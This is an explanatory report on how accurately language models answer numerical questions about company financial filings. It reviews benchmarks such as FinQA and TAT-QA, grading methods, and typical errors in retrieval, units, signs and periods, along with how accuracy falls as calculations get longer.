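# Reliability of Language Models in Financial Question Answering: Where Numerical Answers Can Be Trusted and Where People Must Check

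## What is financial question answering, and what counts as a right answer?

Financial question answering means answering questions about a company from its financial reports. Most questions call for a number, such as how much a profit margin changed or what share of debt falls due next year. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to reply to requests, now answer many such questions but sometimes get them wrong. Their measured error rate depends on the kinds of question in the test and the rule for marking an answer right.

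A filing is a document a company must publish about its finances. Most US public companies file an annual report, the form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, and a shorter form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, describes the fixed order of topics in a 10-K. Most of the material for numerical questions is in Items 7 and 8. Item 8 contains the four main financial statements: the income statement (revenue, costs and profit over the year), the balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on a given date), the statement of cash flows, and the statement of stockholders' equity (the owners' stake). Notes to the statements explain the figures, often with further tables. In Item 7, management's discussion and analysis, the company's managers give their account of the year, including what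 changed from the previous year and which estimates were used to produce the figures.

An independent accountant audits the financial statements, and the chief executive and chief financial officer certify the 10-K. The SEC sets the disclosure requirements but does not vouch for the accuracy of any filing. Companies may report measures that don't follow standard accounting rules if they show how each differs from the nearest standard measure, so one filing can contain more than one profit figure for the same year.

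People ask numerical questions about these documents for different reasons. *Numerical Reasoning for Financial Reports* (Arun, Dhiman and colleagues, 2023) lists investors judging profitability and risk, managers looking for inefficiency, lenders deciding whether a company can meet its obligations, and regulators checking compliance with accounting standards.

### Kinds of question

Questions differ in how much calculation they need. A lookup question needs none, because the reader copies one reported figure. A single-step question takes one arithmetic operation on figures in the filing. A multi-step question takes two or more, with a later operation using the result of an earlier one. Questions also differ in whether the evidence is in a table (table-only), in prose (text-only), or in both (mixed).

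*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test questions on financial reports, uses a single page of Microsoft's accounts as an example. The page has a table of revenue by product, in millions of dollars, and a paragraph below it that gives revenue from commercial cloud services, in billions.

| Question | Calculation needed | Evidence | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was LinkedIn's revenue in 2018? | Lookup | Table-only | Copy one cell | $5,259 million |
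| How much 2018 revenue came from everything except devices? | Single-step | Table-only | 110,360 − 5,134 | $105,226 million |
| By what percentage did gaming revenue change from 2018 to 2019? | Multi-step | Table-only | (11,386 − 10,353) / 10,353 | 9.98% |
| What was commercial cloud revenue for 2017 and 2018 combined? | Single-step | Text-only | 26.6 + 16.2 | $42.8 billion |
| What share of 2019 revenue was commercial cloud? | Single-step | Mixed | 38.1 billion / 125,843 million | 30.28% |

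The last row shows that whether a question has one step or two depends partly on how a test counts steps. The cloud figure is in billions and the total is in millions, so someone has to convert one of them before dividing. Some tests count that conversion as a separate step, which makes the question multi-step.

### The FinQA dataset

The practice of sorting questions by both evidence and number of steps comes from *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Its dataset contains 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages from reports that companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, published between 1999 and 2019. Eleven finance professionals, including certified public accountants and people with business degrees, wrote the questions. For each page, an annotator could write up to two questions that were meaningful for financial analysis and needed calculation. The annotator then wrote out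 the calculation in at most five steps and marked every sentence and table row it used. These marks and written calculations make it possible to sort the questions in both ways.

Table evidence alone is enough to answer 62.43% of the questions, text alone is enough for 23.42%, and the remaining 14.15% need both. The share that needs both is low even though Chen and colleagues encouraged annotators to write such questions. Most questions (59.10%) take one calculation step, while 32.71% take two and 8.19% take three or more. There are no lookup questions. Division makes up 45.29% of all operations because so much financial analysis consists of ratios.

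Each step in FinQA is one of ten operations. Six are mathematical: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, raising to a power, and testing which of two numbers is greater. The other four take the sum, average, maximum or minimum of a table row. Adding up a whole row counts as one step however many cells it has, so the step count is only a rough measure of how much work a question involves.

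The pages are also simpler than a typical filing. Chen and colleagues kept only pages with at most one table, and they dropped tables with complicated nested headings or more than 20 rows, a limit that many full balance sheets exceed. The model receives the right page, which averages fewer than 700 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the test doesn't measure whether the model can find that page in a long report.

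### A worked example

One FinQA question concerns the options that Garmin, a maker of navigation devices, gave its employees. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it vests when the employee has earned that right. The question is how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, taking into account the weighted average fair value of the options. The page does not give the number of shares vested in either year. The reference answer, which the test treats as correct, derives each year's number by dividing the total value of the vested shares by the value of a single option.

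| Year | Total fair value of shares vested, $ thousand (from the text) | Average fair value per option granted, $ (from the table) | Implied shares vested, thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 9,413 | 20.01 | 470.4 |
| 2005 | 8,249 | 9.48 | 870.1 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. 9,413 / 20.01 ≈ 470.4
2. 8,249 / 9.48 ≈ 870.1
3. 470.4 − 870.1 ≈ −399.7

The answer is a fall of about 400,000 shares. In FinQA's notation, the calculation is divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48), subtract(#0, #1), where #0 and #1 are the results of the first two steps. Chen and colleagues call a calculation written this way a program.

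The question requires evidence from both text and a table and takes three steps to answer. Only a small minority of questions in the dataset have either feature. A reader could also make some ordinary mistakes. The sentence and the table both include figures for 2004, which the reader must ignore. The sentence gives the 2006 total as $9,413 with no unit, and the next sentence on the page is in millions, so a reader has to know that Garmin states its accounts in thousands.

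### Three related datasets

Three other collections appear often in research on the subject. TAT-QA has 16,552 questions, each about one table and the paragraphs around it, and includes many lookup questions. *ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) breaks FinQA's calculations into 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions, because investors and analysts tend to ask about a report in sequence, with later questions depending on earlier answers. *MultiHiertt* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2022) has 10,440 questions on documents with longer text and several tables, most of which have layered headings.

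The mix of questions varies a good deal between them, as the following percentages show.

| Dataset | Table-only | Text-only | Mixed | Lookup | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 62.43 | 23.42 | 14.15 | none | 59.10 | 32.71 | 8.19 |
| ConvFinQA | 59.18 | 25.56 | 15.26 | 34.73 | 35.10 | 25.41 | 4.75 |
| TAT-QA | 44.9 | 23.6 | 31.5 | not counted this way | – | – | – |
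| MultiHiertt | 41.02 | 10.24 | 48.74 | not counted this way | 28.94 | 37.76 | 33.31 |

(The step figures for MultiHiertt cover only its questions with a written calculation.)

Accuracy varies with both the number of steps and the kind of evidence, so the same model can earn quite different overall scores on two tests that differ in these ways. Even questions with the same label can require different work. Every text-only question in FinQA needs a calculation, but only 143 of the 3,902 in TAT-QA need arithmetic. Nearly all the rest ask for a word, phrase or figure that the reader can copy.

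### Grading the final number

The strictest way to grade a numerical answer is exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to the reference. *BloombergGPT* (2023), a paper on a language model built for finance, scores the model's direct answers to *ConvFinQA* this way. Under this rule, −400 is a wrong answer to the Garmin question, though few analysts would object to the rounding.

Other researchers allow a tolerance. Arun and colleagues accepted answers within 10% of the reference. In one of their examples, a model correctly chose to divide 16,944 by 181,612 but gave the result as 9.49% instead of the reference 9.3%, which counts as correct under a 10% tolerance. The same tolerance can also allow a more serious error. On the Microsoft page, revenue from Windows was $20,395 million in 2019 and $19,518 million in 2018, a difference of about 4%, so a model that read the wrong column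 would still be marked correct. Year-on-year changes of that size are common in company accounts, so a tolerance wide enough to allow poor arithmetic will often accept a figure from the wrong year too.

Signs and units need their own scoring rules. Zhu and colleagues found that the standard scoring code they adopted ignored minus signs, and they changed it because in finance the sign separates a loss from a profit. Without that change, 399.7 would be marked correct for the Garmin question, even though it reports a rise instead of a fall. They also required the right scale (thousand, million, billion or percent). A scale error has the right digits but the wrong magnitude. In one of their examples, the model gave a closing share price as 0.22 million when the reference answer was 0.22, which scores zero under their rules.

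The scale of a figure, such as thousands or millions, is hard to get right partly because companies often state it only once, in a table heading or a nearby paragraph. A grader that compares only digits will miss scale errors, which can be the most damaging errors for anyone who uses the figure.

### Grading the calculation

A wrong calculation can produce the right number, so Chen and colleagues scored answers to FinQA questions in two ways. Execution accuracy is the share of questions with the right final number, and program accuracy is the share with the right calculation. To compare two calculations, they replaced the figures with symbols and checked whether the expressions were mathematically equivalent, so adding the same two figures in a different order made no difference.

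Execution accuracy tends to overstate a model's accuracy, since some wrong calculations reach the right number by chance. In one of the errors that Chen and colleagues print, the question asked for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's non-vested shares from 2009 to 2010. The share count fell from 762 to 713, and the average value per share was $42 in both years. The reference calculation multiplies each count by 42 before comparing the totals, while the model compared only the counts. Both calculations give −6.4% because the 42 cancels. The model's answer would have been wrong if the value per share had changed.

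Program accuracy can instead mark a correct calculation wrong, because many questions have more than one valid solution. For example, the reference solution for Microsoft's 2018 revenue excluding devices subtracts device revenue from the total. Adding up the other eight product lines also gives exactly $105,226 million, but this calculation uses different figures, so it would not match the reference. Two outside professionals who answered a sample of FinQA questions averaged 91.16% on execution accuracy and 87.49% on program accuracy, and some of that gap may come from valid calculations that did not match the reference.

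Program accuracy also has a practical limit, because it can be measured only when a model writes out its calculation in a form that software can compare. A model that returns just a number can be graded only on that number.

### When the reference answer is doubtful

All of these measures assume that the reference answer is correct, but some reference answers are poor. *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning in Financial Document Question Answering* (Srivastava, Malik and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which one class of Goldman Sachs's assets fell from $55 million at the end of 2016 to $4 million a year later. The question is what the growth rate was, and the printed answer is 55 − 4 = 51, which is just the difference with the sign reversed. The growth rate was about −93%, but a model that gave this answer would be marked wrong. When Tang, E and colleagues (2025) built a newer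 test called FinanceReasoning, they updated 15.6% of the questions they examined from four public datasets, though an update does not necessarily mean that the original answer was wrong.

The Garmin answer has a less visible problem. It divides the value of the shares that vested in 2006 by the value of options granted in 2006. Because most of Garmin's awards vest over five years, much of what vested in 2006 was granted in earlier years, when an option was worth far less.

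The reference calculation can be checked against Garmin's own accounts. Garmin reported 1,231 thousand exercisable options at the end of 2005, which became 2,462 thousand after a two-for-one share split. A year later there were 2,591 thousand, and employees had exercised 994 thousand during the year. About 1.1 million must have vested during 2006 (2,591 − 2,462 + 994 = 1,123 thousand), more than twice the 470 thousand in the reference calculation. Dividing $9,413 thousand by 1,123 thousand gives about $8.40 per option, which fits the average values of $7.28 for options granted in 2004 and $9.48 for those granted in 2005. A model that answers −399.7 by the reference method is still scored as correct on both execution and program accuracy.

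## How does a model get from a filing to a figure, and where do mistakes enter?

A system answers a numerical question about a filing in six stages. Software turns the document into text, and a search picks out the passages that look relevant. The model then chooses the figures it needs, chooses a formula, calculates, and states the result with a unit, a sign and a period. Some systems merge stages but still have to do each job. A mistake at an early stage usually reaches the answer, because the later stages use whatever figures they receive.

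The example income statement below is for Larkfield Tools, a fictional company whose financial year ends on June 30. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and parentheses mark costs.

| | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5,000 | 4,800 | 4,500 |
| Cost of sales | (3,150) | (3,000) | (2,826) |
| Selling and administrative expenses | (1,300) | (1,224) | (1,170) |
| Restructuring charges | | (96) | (54) |
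| Operating income | 550 | 480 | 450 |

The question is by how many percentage points the operating margin before restructuring charges changed from 2024 to 2025. Operating margin is operating income as a share of revenue. Restructuring charges are the costs of closing sites or cutting jobs. Analysts often leave them out because they don't recur every year, so the calculation adds them back:

- 2025: (550 + 0) / 5,000 = 11.0%
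- 2024: (480 + 96) / 4,800 = 12.0%
- Change: 11.0 − 12.0 = −1.0 percentage point

### Turning the document into text

Many systems first convert the filing from a PDF, scan or web page into plain text. This step damages tables most, because a number's meaning depends on its position on the page. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of conversion software, lists errors in which negative figures lose their parentheses, footnote marks stick to numbers, row labels trade places, or the software skips empty cells and shifts the rest of the row left.

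Larkfield had no restructuring charges in 2025, so its table has such a cell. If the software skips it, the 96 moves under 2025 and the 54 under 2024. The margins become 12.9% for 2025 and 11.1% for 2024, and the answer a rise of 1.8 points.

Scanned filings add another source of error, because software can misread digits. In one transcription in *FinCriticalED* (2025), a test of reading financial documents from images, 21,429,000 became 21,829,000. Evaluations usually score such software by counting wrong characters, which gives this error the same weight as a typo in a paragraph. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) argues that confusing a letter is not equivalent to turning 1,250.00 into 12,500.00 or moving a payment from the debit column to the credit column. A high share of correct characters is therefore weak evidence that the accounts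 were transcribed correctly.

### Finding the passage and choosing the figures

Retrieval can return the wrong document. Larkfield's previous annual report has almost the same wording as the current one, but its two latest columns cover 2024 and 2023. A model that compares those columns finds margins of 12.0% and 11.2% and reports a rise of 0.8 points.

It can also return the wrong company's financial statements. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, asked four chatbots each month to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index. The scores were for picking stocks, and to produce them the chatbots had to collect and combine reported figures. One chatbot used the financial statements of Amadeus Fire, an unrelated company, for Amadeus IT Group.

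Once the model has the right page, it still has to pick the right row and column. If it mistakes Larkfield's 2023 column for the prior year, it compares 11.0% with 11.2% and reports a fall of 0.2 points. In *FinanceComplexQA*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected answers to questions about company accounts, investment reports and other financial documents, and found many failures of this kind. Systems retrieved the right table but read the wrong row, or found a paragraph about the right company but got the period wrong.

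In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested ten small models that can run on a single consumer graphics card. The models answered lookup questions, each accompanied by three pages from a recent filing. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 30, 2025. The relevant line has four figures, in millions: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. The correct answer was 3,145, but one model answered −2,874, the figure beside it.

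Agents make similar mistakes when they query tables. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to report how Walmart's domestic and international operations had performed. It queried a table of total income before tax when it needed income from continuing operations, then reported that income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, although it had risen 65.6%.

### Choosing the formula

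If the model reads every Larkfield figure correctly but doesn't add back the restructuring charges, it gets margins of 11.0% and 10.0% and reports a rise of 1.0 point. The correct answer is a fall of 1.0 point. Tracing each figure to its source would not reveal the mistake, since all of them come from the correct rows and years.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) hid numbers in the text of annual reports and asked models to restore them from the tables and surrounding sentences. One real case, which needed more financial knowledge, hid the amount an investment fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture. The venture bought a shopping center called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of that price and wrongly answered $55.9 million.

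The filing's figure was $20.2 million, because a mortgage covered most of the price. The filing doesn't give the full mortgage amount, but a table shows the reporting company's share of the debt ($7.2 million) and its ownership percentage (18.1%). Dividing the debt share by the percentage gives a mortgage of roughly $40 million, which leaves about $22 million for the owners to pay. The fund's 90% of that is about $20 million. Of the tested models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro did this calculation.

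Models also misapply simpler definitions. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw a chatbot judge growth in earnings per share from a single year's figure. In Guan and colleagues' sample, an agent had to assess the significance of one segment of Caterpillar, the machinery maker. The expected answer was 17.5%, the segment's share of revenue from all reportable segments. The agent had retrieved that denominator but used total company revenue instead and got 19.1%.

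### Three ways to calculate

A model can calculate by writing out its working as text, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. No separate program does the arithmetic, so the model can set up a calculation correctly and still write the wrong result. If it gives 576 / 4,800 as 12.5% instead of 12%, Larkfield's margin appears to fall by 1.5 points instead of 2. *RusFinChain* (2026), a Russian-language test of financial reasoning, reports that arithmetic mistakes often occur in the final step, after sound intermediate reasoning. In *QuantEval* (2026), a test of general quantitative finance, models often identified a relevant formula but then made mistakes in the arithmetic or the units.

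Alternatively, the model can write a small program for a computer to run. For Larkfield it might write:

```
margin_2025 = (550 + 0) / 5000
margin_2024 = (480 + 96) / 4800
change = (margin_2025 - margin_2024) * 100
```

The model only specifies the calculation, and the computer does all the arithmetic. *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (2026) trains a model to work this way on *TAT-QA* questions to eliminate arithmetic errors.

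In a third method, the model calls an outside tool. A calculator protects against the same errors as code but performs one operation at a time. A database can also supply the figures, so the model doesn't have to read them from the table, but the model's query must specify the right company, measure and period.

In 2021, systems had to write out a calculation to work at all. When Chen and colleagues had a model answer FinQA questions directly, it got 0.30% right, while their best system that wrote out a calculation got 61.24%. By 2025, models could do much more arithmetic in words. Tang and colleagues tested 13 models doing the arithmetic in words and in code, and counted answers within 0.2% of the reference as correct. Their hard questions need about ten arithmetic operations on average, and their easy ones fewer than two. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the models.

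| Model | Hard, in words | Hard, with code | Easy, in words | Easy, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 50.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 81.1 | 89.1 | 88.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.5 | 61.8 | 83.5 | 74.9 |

Using code helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 a lot on long calculations but made little difference on short ones. Neither model had special training in extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which had that training, gained only about two points on the hard questions. QwQ did worse with code on both sets of questions, so the method also depends on how well a model writes programs. The exact gaps may not hold for current systems reading company accounts, because newer models have replaced the models tested and many of the questions are general finance problems with no filing behind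 them.

### What code leaves in place

A program still runs when its inputs are wrong. If the second line of the Larkfield program uses 480 instead of 480 + 96, the computer returns +1.0 with no error message. *MoCA-Agent* (2026) calls this silent miscomputation. Its examples include adding up the wrong row, flipping a sign and multiplying a ratio by 100.

*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that answers FinQA questions by writing programs, and reviews 100 of its errors. Retrieval caused 9% of them, and another 7% came from faulty questions or reference answers. The other 84% were logical errors, in which the system had the right facts but misused them. In one case, the program calculated a signed difference when the answer should have been the absolute size of the change.

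Tang and colleagues also examined 80 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong while using code, half of them from the hard set. They attributed 32 failures to numerical calculation, 21 to the wrong formula, 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 7 to extracting the wrong figure. Although a computer did the arithmetic, the calculation category includes rounding, unit conversions, percentage formats and signs, which depend on how the model writes the program.

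Databases have their own weak point, the reporting period. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) asked agents for 500 single figures from company accounts and forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 90.8% correctly with a financial database and 19.8% with web search alone. Part of that gap arose because the agent did not commit to an answer in 55% of the web-only cases. GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% correctly with the database and 70.8% with web search. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which runs the database, and the reference answers came from the same source, so the test favors the database.

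Of the 46 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong with the database, 29 involved confusion about the period, and 9 involved a similar but incorrect measure, such as gross production for net production. Only one was a sign error. The database labels a financial year by the calendar year in which it starts, so the year ended March 2023 appears under 2022, and an agent that requested 2023 received the wrong year's revenue. Larkfield's fiscal 2025 began in July 2024, so it would appear under 2024, and a request for 2025 would return figures for fiscal 2026. The tool's documentation omitted this labeling rule, so the tool is partly at fault.

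### Stating the unit, sign and period

A model can calculate correctly and still state the result wrongly. Larkfield's margin fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, a drop of 1.0 percentage point, or 8.3% of its starting value. If the model writes that the margin fell by 1%, a literal reader will conclude that it is now 11.88%. If the model drops the minus sign from the change, the reader will see a rise.

Guan and colleagues give an example from Citibank. An agent working out how pension expense responds to lower interest rates calculated −27 + 21 = −6, then reported a $6 million increase.

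Scale errors also enter here. They don't affect Larkfield's margins as long as both figures in each margin calculation are in millions, because the units cancel. But if the question had asked for 2024 operating income before restructuring charges, the answer would be $576 million, and a model that copied the digits and ignored the heading that gives the table's units would answer $576.

Scale errors can make up a large share of a model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues calculated that forgiving these errors alone would raise the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 37.0% to 57.7%. By that count, about a third of its wrong answers had the right digits. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because they describe 37.0% as the model's accuracy on values, but their results table gives 40.9% for values and 37.0% for answers with both the value and the unit right.

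Nandula found a similar pattern in a different group of small models. He looked at 944 wrong answers in which the model's number appeared in a real line it had quoted from the filing.

| Error | Share of the 944 answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale or unit | 57% |
| Right line, wrong period or column | 30% |
| Wrong item | 13% |

Leaving out the 30 questions whose pages never state their units lowers the share of scale and unit errors only to 54%, though the missing units might explain the errors on those questions. The sample excludes wrong answers without a valid quotation, so these percentages don't describe all of the models' mistakes.

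A scale error is harder to spot in a ratio than in a dollar amount, such as a large company's earnings appearing as $576. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a company had a $1.4 billion credit facility, of which $945.5 million was a revolving loan, and the question asked for the loan's share of the total. The correct calculation converts 1.4 billion to 1,400 million and gives 67.5%. The model divided 945.5 by 1,000 instead and got 94.6%, which is also a believable share. Their best system scored 61.24% on all questions, but 43.88% on those whose calculation needs a constant that isn't among the reported figures, such as the 1,000 that converts billions to millions.

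### Error analyses from 2021 and 2026

Chen and colleagues examined 50 of that system's errors by hand. Retrieval caused 15% of them, even though the system had to search only a single page. About half of the rest came from missing financial knowledge, such as how to calculate the used portion of a company's credit line. The other half were mainly failures of numerical reasoning, such as mistakes in long calculations, unit conversions and matching numbers to years. Many errors involved both.

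Recent systems make a different mix of errors. Guan and colleagues took 190 wrong answers from agents that could query financial tables and classified each by its earliest cause.

| Earliest cause | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported source figure | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, formula, method or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that are not comparable | 8 | 4.2% |
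| Wrong period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting relationship | 2 | 1.1% |

Arithmetic errors are nearly absent, as they should be when code and calculators do the arithmetic. The shares for the other error types are less certain, because a language model assigned the categories and no person validated them. They also depend on how the categories are defined. Wrong periods make up 1.6% of errors here and 63% in Kim and Huang's analysis. The unusual year labels in Kim and Huang's database explain part of that difference, and a figure from the wrong column can count as either a wrong period or a wrong source. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test on SEC filings, uses yet another set of categories, with separate ones for the wrong company, measure, period and unit.

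Cheng and colleagues describe, without giving counts, the mistakes that systems tend to make after finding relevant evidence. Systems compared periods that don't match, confused percentage changes with percentage-point changes, lost minus signs in cash-flow tables, and used whole-company figures to answer questions about one segment. Some of these systems could run tools and revise their answers before replying, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that access to tools is not enough. A system also has to keep track of each number's row label, period, unit and company.

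Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk likewise chose not to publish error rates, because these depend so heavily on the request's wording and the model version. Their examples include a chatbot that combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price and another that added debt in dollars to a market value in euros. The chatbots' arithmetic improved between April 2025 and January 2026, but in January 2026 they still made recurring errors in finding, interpreting and processing figures.

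They warn of a "fluency trap", in which a well-written explanation keeps readers from noticing that the numbers are wrong. Asking the chatbot to correct itself did not always help. In one case, its reply stated that its figure for a company's return on equity was wrong, then used the same figure in further calculations.

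## Do answers get worse as a question needs more steps?

Accuracy usually falls as a question needs more steps, but how much it falls depends on what the extra steps involve. A second operation on figures the model has already read tends to lower accuracy only slightly, while a step that requires another formula lowers it more.

### FinQA's results from 2021

Chen and colleagues broke down the results of their best system by the number of steps in the reference calculation.

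| FinQA questions | Right final number, % | Right calculation, % |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 67.61 | 65.28 |
| Two steps | 59.08 | 56.37 |
| More than two steps | 22.78 | 21.52 |
| Any number of steps, with a constant | 43.88 | 39.80 |

Constants include unit conversion factors and numbers such as the 3 used to turn a three-year total into an average. Current models are far more accurate than this system, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but they can still be used to test the common assumption that errors multiply from step to step.

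If each step had the same chance of error, regardless of the other steps, a one-step accuracy of 67.61% would imply a two-step accuracy of 45.7% (0.6761 × 0.6761). Each further step would multiply the accuracy by 0.6761 again.

| Steps | Predicted accuracy, % | Measured accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.7 | 59.1 |
| 3 | 30.9 | 22.8 for three to five steps together |
| 4 | 20.9 | |
| 5 | 14.1 | |

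The system scored 13 percentage points higher than predicted on two-step questions. On longer questions it scored below the three-step prediction, but some of those questions have four or five steps, for which the prediction is lower. The group is also small. The published percentages fit 18 correct answers out of 79, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 33%. The results on longer questions therefore neither confirm nor contradict the multiplication rule.

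The two-step result suggests that errors have shared causes. A system that retrieves the wrong table row will get every step that uses it wrong, while one that understands the question and finds the right rows will probably get every step right. Errors therefore tend to cluster in the same questions. In the extreme case where every failure came from misreading the page, accuracy would stay at 67.6% however long the calculation was.

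A second step may also add little work. A percentage change needs a division after the subtraction, but no new figures.

A slightly richer model allows for both kinds of error. The system can fail once in reading the page and the question, and again at each step. This model fits the one-step and two-step scores if reading succeeds 77.4% of the time and each step succeeds 87.4% of the time. It then predicts 51.6% for three steps and 39.4% for five, both far above the measured 22.8%. So something else made long questions hard for this system, possibly its retriever or its training data. The retriever passed on only three facts, so a calculation that needed four rows or sentences was missing at least one. Long calculations were also rare in training. If the 6,251 training questions had the same mix as the whole dataset, only about 500 of them had three or more steps.

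In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets with models that included GPT-4. Their charts show accuracy falling as the number of steps increases, except on ConvFinQA, where models answered two-step questions more accurately than one-step questions. The researchers suggest that references to earlier parts of the conversation may explain the exception.

They also warn that in real documents, one source of difficulty rarely varies on its own. MultiHiertt, for example, has both longer calculations and more complicated tables than FinQA. Missing or wrong evidence accounted for 52% of the errors that Srivastava and colleagues classified in MultiHiertt, compared with 35% in FinQA. A lower score on MultiHiertt could reflect the longer calculations, the harder tables, or both.

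### Questions built by chaining formulas

*FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) controls the number of steps directly by generating its questions. A language model wrote 424 questions in Chinese that each need one financial formula, and experts checked them. A program then joined two, three or four of these questions so that the answer to one became an input to another. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of the reference. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with what the multiplication rule predicts from its one-formula score.

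| Formulas | Questions | In words, % | Predicted, % | With code, % | Predicted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 424 | 88.4 | – | 89.6 | – |
| 2 | 271 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 82.7 | 80.3 |
| 3 | 194 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 71.9 |
| 4 | 57 | 42.1 | 61.1 | 54.4 | 64.5 |

When the model did its arithmetic in words, the rule matched its results on questions with two and three formulas almost exactly. This makes sense because the joined parts are separate problems with their own text and formulas, so they share fewer causes of error than the steps of a FinQA calculation. When it used code, the model did better than the rule predicted on questions with three formulas, perhaps because code removes the arithmetic errors that can occur at any step.

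Both methods did much worse than predicted on questions that needed four formulas. There were only 57 such questions, but GPT-4o also did much worse than predicted on them (14.0% in words, against a predicted 28.2%), so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Joining the parts seems to create errors of its own. He and colleagues found 58 three-formula questions that GPT-4o got wrong with code even though it had solved each of the three parts correctly on its own. Those make up about half of its failures on three-formula questions. They identified 64 errors in the 58 answers:

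| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Wrong formula or wrong version of it | 34 |
| Wrong value taken from the question | 18 |
| Unit conversion | 9 |
| Code that would not run | 3 |

The model could evidently apply the formulas, since it had just used them. When the problems were presented together, it used the wrong formula or put the wrong value in it. However, these questions are not about filings, and many concern insurance, banking or investment funds. The links between steps may be clearer in a company's accounts than in unrelated problems joined by a program.

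### FAITH's four types of reasoning

Zhang and colleagues built FAITH, the test with hidden numbers, from Item 7 of annual reports that S&P 500 companies filed in 2024. For each hidden number, the prompt included the tables, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences just before and after the gap. This material averaged about 12,800 characters and 19 tables. The prompt also specified the type of the missing value, such as a percentage or an amount, because either could follow "revenue increased by".

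Some numbers in a report can't be worked out from its tables. To remove them, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether each hidden number could be recovered, and kept it only if all three answered yes. The remaining 2,406 numbers, from 453 companies, form what they call the main split. For a smaller pilot split, financial experts chose and classified 300 numbers from nine companies.

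They sorted the numbers into four types:

- A direct lookup copies one table cell.
- A comparative calculation uses one measure across periods or categories, as in year-on-year growth.
- A bivariate calculation combines two measures, as in gross margin.
- A multivariate calculation uses three or more measures or a chain of operations.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the three models.

| Type | Main split, items | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Pilot, items | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
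|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | 1,606 | 97.0 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 212 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Comparative | 635 | 82.6 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 58 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 87.9 |
| Bivariate | 135 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 77.8 | 22 | 81.8 | 95.5 | 72.7 |
| Multivariate | 10 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 30.0 | 8 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 37.5 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from each type to the next in both splits. On the main split, Gemini's accuracy rises through the first three types and drops only at the last.

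Claude's dip on comparative calculations is probably a misprint. Its overall score on the main split is 95.6%, but the four printed scores can't average more than about 93%, however they are weighted. A comparative score near 96% would make the figures consistent, and Claude's accuracy would then fall steadily too.

The question types are also only a loose guide to the number of steps. Percentage growth, a comparative calculation, takes two steps. Gross margin is bivariate but takes only one, dividing gross profit by revenue. A model could therefore do better on bivariate questions even if more steps cause more errors.

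The multivariate results come from very few questions. On the main split, Claude's 80% and Gemini's 90% differ by one answer out of ten. Claude got three of eight right in the pilot and eight of ten on the main split, so its true accuracy on such questions could be almost anything between those results. Multivariate questions are scarce partly because managers mostly repeat or compare figures from their tables. In the pilot, where experts assigned the types, 71% of the recoverable numbers were lookups. An analyst's own questions may well need longer calculations.

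The selection method probably makes the test somewhat too easy. In the pilot, experts judged 300 numbers recoverable, but all three models agreed on only 276 of them. The same rule on the main split would have removed the numbers that models found doubtful, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these may be the hardest. They also assigned each number in the main split a type by a vote among the models that had restored it correctly. The four types cover 2,386 items, which leaves 20 without a type, most likely because no model restored them.

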